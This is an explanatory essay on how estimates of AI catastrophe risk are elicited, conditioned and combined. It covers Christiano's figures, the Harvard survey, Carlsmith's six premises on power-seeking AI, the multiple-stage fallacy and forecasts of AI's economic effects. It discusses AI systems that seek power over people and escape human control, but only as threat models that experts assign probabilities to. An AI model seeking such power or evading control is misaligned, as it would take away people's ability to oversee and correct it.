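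At about the same time he told a podcast that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai reported this under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which gives only the top of the range. The online table lists him at 50%, which is the 46% rounded. The figures differ because takeover with mass death is a much narrower outcome than a ruined future, but a reader who saw both might think he had changed his mind or that one of the writers had made a mistake.

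When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently. He added, "If that happens, then most people could die." Mint's article *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reported in its headline that AI could "kill" most people. The headline omits both conditions, though the article quotes them in full. In the same statement, Christiano also claimed, without any condition, that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

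Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) has the transcript. He opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

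He declined to put a number on "high" because there was no model to derive one from. But Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. His November estimate might be higher. Infobae also reports that over those two months he raised the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds.

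Christiano's estimates of 50% in 2023 and 15% in 2026 cover different events, so the drop doesn't show that he has become much less worried. The 15% is the chance that a sufficiently capable system will exist, escape control and cause a catastrophe, all before late 2029. The 2023 figure covered a period that began only once powerful AI existed, and it included disasters without any takeover. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a sufficiently capable system will exist in time. Then his 15% implies a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does, which is higher than the 22% he gave to takeover in 2023 with no deadline.

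Christiano also said in the lecture that if we developed AI as quickly as we could and in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real chance was much lower, because people would not develop it that way. This condition concerns how people build the system, so it would matter even if everyone agreed that someone will build it.

The condition is also easy to drop. In his introduction to the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes the risk as perhaps as high as 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". Later in the same sentence he talks about driving the risk down "from 50%", as if that were Christiano's forecast. Infobae reports the 50% estimate with its condition and adds that Christiano expects the real probability to be much lower.

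The 50% estimate wasn't new in 2026 either, though the three-year deadline was. In a discussion of his 2023 figures, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% all things considered. He cautioned that "no effort" was hard to define, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to fix some of the problems.

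### Assuming that nobody gets in the way

The survey at Harvard University in March 2026 used a similar condition. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, and Nate Soares ran it at an event about Soares's book and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In a parenthesis added to AI Impacts' broad question, they told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

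About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

Audience members chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% (counted as 50%) to 60–80% (counted as 70%). The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The 20-point jump in the median therefore exaggerates how much the event changed people's answers, just as a jump from 5% to 10% exaggerated the change among AI researchers.

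The first sentence of the abstract mentions "unimpeded AI development", but the second gives the 70% as the estimated probability of "existential risk from advanced AI" without stating any condition. Anyone who quotes only the second sentence passes on a merged answer. Kestin and Soares do list the added instruction among the possible reasons for the gap between the audience's answers and the AI researchers' median of 5%.

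Other estimates give a rough idea of how much of the gap the instruction could explain. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the 2020 survey of safety researchers the median risk rose from about 10% to about 25%, a factor of about 2.5, if people made no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano's 2023 figures for AI systems that humans build rose from 15% to 50%, a factor of about 3.3. If the instruction multiplied the AI researchers' answers by 2.5, their median would be 12.5%, still far below the audience's 50% before the talk. Their mean would rise from 16.2% to about 40%, much closer to the audience's 50.5%.

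The real effect is probably smaller. Companies that nobody impedes can still work on safety, so the Harvard condition is milder than "no effort", and answers that are already high have little room to rise. The instruction probably explains some of the difference in means but only a little of the difference in medians. Most of the rest is probably due to differences in who answered.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and add that some people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers after the talk. The AI researchers could also be biased, since people who think AI is very dangerous may avoid a career in it. Kestin and Soares also note that results from one event with one speaker may not generalise. Only ten people described themselves as experts, of whom two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

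None of this affects the comparison between the two Harvard rounds, because both used the same condition. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up, which is decent evidence that the event made its audience more worried about unimpeded development. The result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because nobody asked them how likely unimpeded development is, and some of them may have expected governments to step in.

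### A title that begins with "if"

The book behind the event, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has its condition in the title. Without the first four words, the title becomes a forecast that everyone will die, which would also require P(D) to be close to 100%. There seems to be no documented case of anyone reporting the title as that forecast, and a condition at the start of a title is harder to leave out than one in a questionnaire's instructions.

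The confusion is more likely to come from comparing the title with estimates of a different probability. The book's website collects experts' p(doom) figures, which If Anyone Builds It defines as their probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly disastrous outcome. That probability is not conditional on anyone building superintelligence. Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of existing, sees no danger from weaker AI, and reports a p(doom) of 5% therefore agrees completely with the title.

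## Combining separate answers into one estimate

Multiplying one expert's answers to the two questions gives that expert's joint probability. But surveys ask many experts and usually publish one average for each question. Multiplying those averages can give a badly wrong joint probability, even if every expert's answers are coherent.

### Multiply first, then average

Suppose three experts answer the development question with 90%, 50% and 10%. Their danger answers are 50%, 10% and 2%. The means are 50% and 20.7%, and the product of the means is 10.3%. The mean of the experts' own joint probabilities depends on who gave which danger answer:

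| | P(D) | Danger, same order | Joint | Danger, reversed | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 50% | 45% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 50% | 5% |
| Mean | 50% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 3.9% |

The published averages would be the same in both cases. Yet the mean joint probability is 16.7% if the people who expect the system also think it dangerous, and 3.9% if the doubters do. If p is an expert's P(D) and q is the same expert's danger answer, then

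mean joint probability = mean(p) × mean(q) + covariance(p, q)

To get the covariance, take how far each expert's p and q lie from the mean, multiply the two distances, and average the results. Expert 1 is 40 points above the mean on development and 29.3 points above it on danger, which gives 11.7%. Expert 2 is exactly at the mean on development and adds nothing. Expert 3 is below the mean on both, and two negative numbers multiply to a positive 7.5%. The average of the three is 6.4%, and 10.3% plus 6.4% is 16.7%. With the danger answers reversed, the covariance is −6.4%. (Some spreadsheet functions divide by one less than the number of people, which would give 9.6% here and the wrong total.)

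The covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude, which is 6.9% in this example. A reader who knew only the means and standard deviations could therefore place the mean joint probability only between 3.5% and 17.2%. Assuming a covariance of zero would be a guess, because there is little evidence on whether forecasts of early dates and high danger go together. Researchers have to multiply each person's answers before averaging them, which they can't do if they put one question to each half of the sample.

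Working backwards has the same problem. In the first case, dividing the mean joint probability by the mean P(D) gives 33.5%, although the mean danger answer is 20.7%. The 33.5% is also an average of the danger answers, but it weights each expert by P(D), so Expert 1 counts nine times as much as Expert 3. This weighting is partly justified, because if the system does arrive, Expert 1 will have understood its development better than Expert 3. But 20.7% is the right figure for someone who wants the experts' average view of danger.

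The product of the medians can also differ from the median joint probability. In the example, the median answers are 50% and 10%, and their product happens to equal the median joint probability of 5% in both of the orders shown. If the experts' danger answers are instead 10%, 50% and 2%, their joint probabilities are 9%, 25% and 0.2%, and the median is 9%. If the danger answers are 50%, 2% and 10%, the median joint probability is 1%. Medians have no correction term like the covariance for means, so calculating the median joint probability requires the individual answers.

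### Ord's two steps and Carlsmith's six

One person's estimate has no such problem, provided that both parts cover the same system and the same dates. The philosopher Toby Ord explained his 10% risk from AI this century in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that we survive the transition and stay in charge of our future. That leaves a 20% chance of failure, and 50% × 20% is 10%, so the figures agree. (Multiplying 50% by the 80% gives 40%, which is the chance that the system arrives and things go well.)

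Because Ord gave both estimates, a reader can replace one of them. Someone who accepts his 20% danger estimate but is 90% sure that the system will arrive this century would put the combined risk at 18%.

Other estimates have more steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the path to one kind of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems ("advanced, planning, strategically aware"). These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

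Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to its superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It did so under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives their median answers from May 2023:

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
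|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
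| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith reported about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He didn't want readers to rely on the number. The result ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

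In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell how much of the change was about development and how much was about danger. It can't all have come from the first premise, because even a 100% chance that APS systems become feasible would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about routes outside the list.

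The 7.9% is roughly Carlsmith's answer to the danger question, if D means that APS systems become feasible by 2070. (The later premises cover whether anybody then builds and deploys them.) The superforecasters directly estimated a 1% chance that all six premises hold. Dividing that by their 80% for the first premise gives a danger answer of a little over 1%, about a sixth of Carlsmith's. But they were more confident than he was that the systems would be feasible, which can't be seen by comparing their overall 1% with his 5%.

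Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's answer is eight times the forecasters'. The sixth accounts for another factor of more than two, and Carlsmith sees it as largely a question of ethics, on which he has less reason to defer to good forecasters.

### Why the product was 0.2% and the direct estimate 1%

The superforecasters' direct estimate is about five times the product of their premise answers. The gap could come from individual forecasters giving incoherent probabilities or, as Carlsmith notes, from multiplying medians.

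Nine reviewers of his report gave probabilities for all six premises, and their answers show how large that effect can be. Multiplying the six mean answers together gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, twice as much, because some of the same people gave high answers to nearly every premise. The difference reverses with medians here, since the product of the median answers is 9.6% but the median of the reviewers' own products is 3.5%.

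So multiplying medians can by itself put the estimate off by a factor of almost three in either direction, which could explain a good part of the superforecasters' gap. Some forecasters may also have disliked giving answers below 1%. Carlsmith published a spreadsheet of individual answers, so anybody could multiply each forecaster's six numbers and compare the result with the same person's direct estimate. However, the spreadsheet mostly contains answers from before the forecasters discussed the questions as a team, while the published medians come from afterwards.

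Good Judgment also asked three questions about when AGI will arrive and one about the danger from it. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance that both happen. This doesn't conflict with the 1%, because the 2.4% allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe. But it would be wrong to multiply the 6% by the 80% from the first premise, because the 80% is for APS systems by 2070, not AGI. Carlsmith accepts that 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are compatible in principle, but wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

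### Do long chains push estimates down?

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying a list of stages. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave each about 50%, and arrived at 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

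Yudkowsky's most important complaint is that people judge each stage without considering what they would have learned from the earlier ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and an expert thinks the AI industry is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing if the industry is careful and an 80% chance if it is careless. Before anything happens, the expert therefore gives each failure a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances together gives about 6%.

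But every failure is evidence that the industry is careless. The chance of another failure is 68% after one failure, 76% after two, and 79% after three. The correct product is 50% × 68% × 76% × 79%, or about 21%, more than three times as high. The mistake is the same as ignoring the covariance among the three experts, except that here the correlated answers all come from one person.

Knowing the rule may not be enough. Yudkowsky reports from his own observation that people who only imagine the early stages happening revise their opinions less than people who see them happen. This fits the card experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which supposing an event changed judgements less than learning of it.

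He also thinks that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who should give each of six stages 95%, for a product of 74%, may write 85% to avoid seeming overconfident, which lowers the product to 38%. A sceptic can then make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this worry as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report. His own answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, but his direct estimate was 65%.

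The other complaint is that the harm may happen even if one of the stages doesn't. Carlsmith agrees, and calls his product a lower bound. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of his definition might seek power. He adds a percentage point or two to cover such cases. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought they mattered more, and gave 30% to the six-premise catastrophe and 35–40% to an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

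The objection is to how people estimate the conditional probabilities, not to multiplying them, which gives the right answer if the estimates are right. Learning that earlier stages have happened can make later ones more or less likely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, in which case an expert who ignored the earlier stages would give the fifth premise too high a probability.

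Jeff Kaufman made the fullest reply in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman pointed out that his figures were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. For instance, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business given that society hadn't collapsed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none that seemed likely enough to matter. He admitted that it is really hard to imagine having seen all the earlier stages succeed, and thought this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

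But Kaufman thought the method was still better than guessing the final number. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he said this works much better than estimating the overall rate directly. This only partly supports the method, because businesses can measure how many customers complete each step, and nobody can measure the steps towards an AI takeover. Kaufman also noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, and asked for more examples of it failing or succeeding.

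Even the Trump example is weaker than it looks. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later wiki article, accepts that a low forecast in August 2015 might have been reasonable, and says Silver's mistake was probably the 50% he gave to each of the last two stages. If Trump had a 74% chance of passing both of those stages once he had passed the first four, the overall 2% would still be correct if each of the first four had a chance of about 40%. So the markets' 74% shows that Silver was probably wrong about the late stages, but it doesn't show that 2% was too low.

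Carlsmith's defence is that a short argument can mislead too, because a single question can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tested this on himself by cutting the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He again rounds this to 5%. The shorter argument should, if anything, have given a higher estimate, because it no longer requires strong incentives. He acknowledges that he had long been thinking in terms of six premises, so the agreement doesn't prove much.

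The combined estimate also depends on how the problem is framed. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks what it would take to have a catastrophe, when he could have asked what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares made a similar objection. If survival requires six things to go right, and a cautious person gives each of them 80%, the chance of survival is only 26%. Under this framing, reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes disaster look likely.

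*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same danger in lists of alternatives. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is about 10%. If the person instead gives each route 5% because 1% feels too confident, the combined estimate rises to about 40%. Long lists can therefore make an estimate too low when every item has to happen, or too high when any one of them is enough.

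It is sensible to ask each person for the overall probability as well as the parts, and to have them compare it with the product of the parts. Good Judgment did this with the superforecasters. It described the objection to them and asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the overall probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

### From about 15% to 1.6%

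Another survey collected both kinds of answer. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's premises. It left out the first premise and had respondents assume that somebody invents AGI, so all its results are answers to the danger question and should be compared with Carlsmith's 7.9% rather than his 5%.

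The average answers to the six steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate of catastrophe was 23.2%. For the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The product was lower than the direct estimate both times, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth in the first case and a quarter in the second. Some of the gap may come from multiplying averages, and some from routes to catastrophe that the six steps don't cover.

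The essay's headline figure is much lower, at 1.6%. It is the geometric mean of 5,000 products. For each product, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The author puts their arithmetic mean at perhaps around 15%.

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it can be far below the arithmetic mean:

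| Two equally likely risks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 49% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.01% and 49% | 24.5% | 0.7% |

The probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risks. If half of 2,000 futures have a 1% risk and half have a 49% risk, catastrophe happens in 10 of the first thousand and 490 of the second, or 25% of the total. Lowering the 1% to 0.01% prevents only about 10 of those 500 catastrophes, but it cuts the geometric mean to a tenth of its value. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were.

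This was the main criticism of the essay when it appeared on an online forum, and it seems to refute the headline. If one simulated world in twenty has at least a 50% risk, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The low number came from the choice of average, not from a drop in respondents' worry or any new reason for optimism in the survey.

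The author borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The essay illustrates it with an example from Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes either ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is still a 50% chance that none exist, so seeing none shouldn't surprise us. The average is misleading here because the question is whether any civilisations exist, not how many. With AI, the numbers being averaged are already probabilities of catastrophe, so if the coin decides between a 1% and a 49% risk, the chance of catastrophe before the flip is their average, 25%.

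In the forum discussion, the author replied that respondents had given single figures for things they were unsure about, and that this uncertainty makes low risks more common than people realise. But a single probability can already include such uncertainty. Someone who can't decide between 1% and 49% should write 25%, and shouldn't lower it for being unsure.

The case for geometric averages is stronger when combining several people's forecasts of one event. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds because it gives more weight to someone who is confident that the risk is tiny. For answers of 1% and 49%, it gives about 9%. Using it is reasonable, though whether it predicts better than the arithmetic mean is an empirical question. It is still a choice about whom to trust, and the essay's 1.6% depends heavily on that choice.

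The simulation is also, in the essay's words, "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The simulation takes each step's answer from a randomly chosen respondent, which removes the covariance between the answers each person gave. For the three experts, this would give a mean joint probability of 10.3% in either order. For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, it would lower the mean from 11.2% to 5.6%.

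The essay is more useful on what to do about a spread of risks. In the forum discussion, its author compared this to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician did terrible work. A house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who did the wiring might put the risk at 10%, which is the right number for pricing insurance. But it would be worth paying somebody to find out, because the owner of a dangerous house should rewire it at once and the owner of a safe one needn't do much.

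## Surveys that ask for every part separately

Several calculations in the earlier sections needed a number that nobody had collected. For example, AI Impacts never asked how likely a catastrophe is if nobody builds HLMI, so readers can only guess why its 2023 respondents' average estimate was lower when they assumed HLMI. A survey can fill such gaps by asking each person for the probability of every scenario, the probability of the outcome in each scenario, and the overall probability of the outcome.

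Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about each part separately for the US economy. They think that debates often merge three questions: how capable AI will become, what that will do to the economy, and how governments should respond. The first is a development question, and the second has the same form as the danger question, with economic growth in place of catastrophe.

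### Three scenarios and an overall forecast

Respondents read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and taxis can drive themselves anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, whether or not anyone is using it.

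Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes four times: once for each scenario, and once all things considered. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 summary, which has the same title as the paper, the survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. These are the median answers about the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), where "2050" means average yearly growth over the five years before 2050:

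| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 69 | 52 | 38 | 401 |
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Growth in 2050, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth in 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5%, which is close to recent growth, mostly reflects doubts about AI's economic effects rather than about the technology itself. On average, they gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%. Even if AI can outdo people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% two decades later, somewhat below the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. In their written comments, economists most often attributed this to the time businesses take to adopt a new technology, as they did with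 electricity.

The separate answers also let a reader check the total, because the rule for the unconditional forecast works for growth rates too. The economists' average probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for 2050 were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%. Multiplying each probability by its growth forecast and adding the results gives 2.6%, close to the 2.5% they forecast directly. For the AI experts, the same calculation gives 3.7%, but their direct forecast was 3.0%. Medians needn't combine exactly, so this gap doesn't prove that any individual was incoherent, but some AI experts may not have fully included their own rapid scenario in their overall forecast.

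A difference between forecasts for two scenarios isn't necessarily an effect of AI. The median economist expects 55.0% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues convert this 4.2-percentage-point gap to about 10 million lost jobs, but caution that the two worlds would probably differ in other ways. A respondent may, for instance, take rapid progress as evidence that governments have not intervened in the industry.

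### Checking the answers against each other

Karger and colleagues ran a series of coherence checks on each person's median forecasts. The most important one is that an all-things-considered forecast must lie between the lowest and highest forecasts for the individual scenarios. If the village has a 2% chance of a flood with the dam and a 10% chance without it, the overall chance must be between 2% and 10%, however likely the council is to build the dam.

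AI Impacts couldn't have run this check, because it had no question about futures without HLMI.

Another check multiplies each person's scenario probabilities by their forecasts for those scenarios, as in the calculation above, and compares the result with their direct answer. As printed in the appendix, the rule flags an answer only if the two differ by more than five times the direct answer. Someone who directly forecast 2.5% growth would pass unless their separate answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. For employment, someone who forecast 60% could never fail, because the difference would have to exceed 300 percentage points. Unless the appendix misprints the rule, this check did almost nothing to catch inconsistent answers.

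The remaining checks are mainly meant to catch slips. They flag people whose forecasts don't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress, whose 2030 and 2050 answers point in opposite directions, or who disagree with more than 85% of the other respondents about the direction of an effect. They also flag growth below −2% or above 30%, and workforce shares that add up to more than 100%. Some of these answers could be reasonable, and the checks were used to find out whether people meant them.

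Karger and colleagues emailed the flagged economists, AI experts and superforecasters, showed them the flagged answers and explained the check. Respondents were free to revise any of their answers, and those who spent a long time on it got an extra $50. After that, the researchers excluded a respondent's answers for a given outcome and year only if their overall forecast fell outside the range of their scenario forecasts.

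The sample sizes show how many people still gave an overall forecast that was impossible given their own scenarios. Of the 69 economists, 3 dropped out of the growth results for 2030 and 5 out of those for 2050. For the share of adults in the workforce, the numbers were 6 and 9. Among the 401 members of the public, 106 and 115 dropped out for growth, and 133 and 143 for the workforce, or up to about a third. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the economists were invited to correct their answers. But many people don't make their forecasts consistent without help, as the card experiments described earlier would suggest.

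Removing these answers changed the results little. The economists' median for growth in 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the public's for 2050 fell from 5% to 4.5%. The checks therefore matter less for the medians than for any analysis that relies on each person's answers being consistent with each other.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

In one such analysis, Karger and colleagues tested the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who make different economic forecasts mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about what it would do to the economy. They split the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, into parts that add up to the total.

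They explain the method with two invented forecasters of GDP growth, called F and G here. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which measure how unsure each forecaster is.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 40% | 8% ± 0.9 | 2% ± 0.6 |
| G | 10% | 6% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

If we draw many futures, half from F's beliefs and half from G's, progress is rapid in 25% of them, and four fifths of the rapid ones come from F. Average growth in the rapid futures is therefore 7.6%, closer to F's figure than to G's. In the other futures, average growth is 2.24%.

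If both forecasters use these two averages but keep their own probabilities, only their disagreement about AI remains. F then expects growth of 4.38% (40% × 7.6% + 60% × 2.24%), and G expects 2.78%. Each forecast is 0.80 percentage points from the midpoint, and 0.80 squared is about 0.65.

Comparing F's and G's growth figures within each kind of future isolates their disagreement about effects. In the rapid futures, F's 8% and G's 6% differ from the weighted average of 7.6% by 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Averaging the squares of these differences, with four fifths of the weight on F, gives 0.64. The same calculation for the other futures gives 0.04. Weighting the two results by 25% and 75% gives 0.19.

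The rest of the variance is uncertainty that each forecaster admits to, about which scenario will happen and about growth within it:

| Source of the spread | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.65 | 11% |
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.47 | 8% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.19 | 3% |

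F and G therefore fit Cunningham's description. They disagree more than three times as much about AI as about its effects. The real economists turned out to be very different:

| Forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about scenario probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Adults in the workforce, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
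| Adults in the workforce, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 86% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 81% | 19% | 0.1% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects is roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about the probabilities. The pattern is the same for the AI experts, the superforecasters and the public.

The economists still disagree about how quickly AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in every scenario. The quartiles for the probability of rapid progress are 6.7% and 20%. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to the median growth forecast for 2030, so moving from one quartile to the other changes expected growth by only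 about 0.13 points. By comparison, the quartiles for growth if progress is rapid are 2.9% and 4.5%, which are 1.6 points apart.

The result may therefore not hold for catastrophe. If only the rapid scenario could lead to catastrophe, disagreement about development would matter a great deal, because an expert who gave that scenario 20% would put the joint probability three times as high as an expert who gave it 6.7% and thought it equally dangerous. Only a survey that asked the same set of separate questions about catastrophe could settle this.

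Karger and colleagues also compared the economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability with the rest. If progress is rapid, the first group expected slightly lower growth than the others in 2030 (3.3% against 3.5%) but higher growth in 2050 (4.0% against 3.3%). Economists who thought rapid progress was more likely therefore didn't consistently expect it to have larger effects.

### Answers that the analysis had to drop

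The decomposition needs a full range of outcomes for every scenario, but respondents gave a range (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. For slow and moderate progress they gave a single figure. Karger and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each of the two ranges and worked out each respondent's implied forecast for slow and moderate progress combined.

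For some people, the calculation had no possible answer. Suppose somebody gives rapid progress a 20% chance and is 90% sure that growth would then exceed 4%. Their overall probability of growth above 4% must then be at least 18%. If the same person puts the 90th percentile of their overall forecast at 4%, they give growth above 4% only a 10% chance. These answers contradict each other, and the calculation gives the combined slow and moderate scenario a negative variance, which is impossible.

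The analysis dropped answers that implied a negative variance. These came from 22% to 42% of the public, depending on the outcome and year, 10% to 30% of AI experts, and 0% to 17% of superforecasters. (For economists, the paper's text gives 11% to 21%, but its table shows about 6% to 16%.) Some of these people's answers may have been coherent, since a poorly fitting curve can also produce a negative variance.

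The exclusions may have biased the result. A negative variance is most likely for someone who thinks rapid progress is quite probable and would have large effects, but who gives a narrow overall range, so dropping such people removes some of those for whom the scenario's probability matters most. This is unlikely to overturn the fifty-to-one ratio for economists, because the analysis kept at least 84% of their answers, but the results for the public are less reliable.

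Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also makes the decomposition count some disagreement about the pace of AI progress as disagreement about its effects. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress 10%, and both expect growth of 2.0% if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. One gives slow progress 60% and moderate progress 30%, and the other gives 15% and 75%. They disagree only about how fast AI will progress, but in the combined scenario the first expects growth of 2.2% and the second 2.5%. This 0.3-point gap is only a small part of the overall spread, since by the paper's figures economists' expectations in the combined scenario have a standard deviation of about half a point.

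Karger and colleagues name two further limits. Each scenario covers abilities ranging from writing novels to plumbing, so one respondent may picture brilliant software and clumsy robots while another pictures both advancing together. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so someone who expects AI to go far beyond the description will forecast more growth than someone who expects it to barely qualify. That difference too looks like disagreement about economics. Based on the written comments, Karger and colleagues think respondents pictured the scenarios in broadly similar ways and that these problems explain little of the disagreement.

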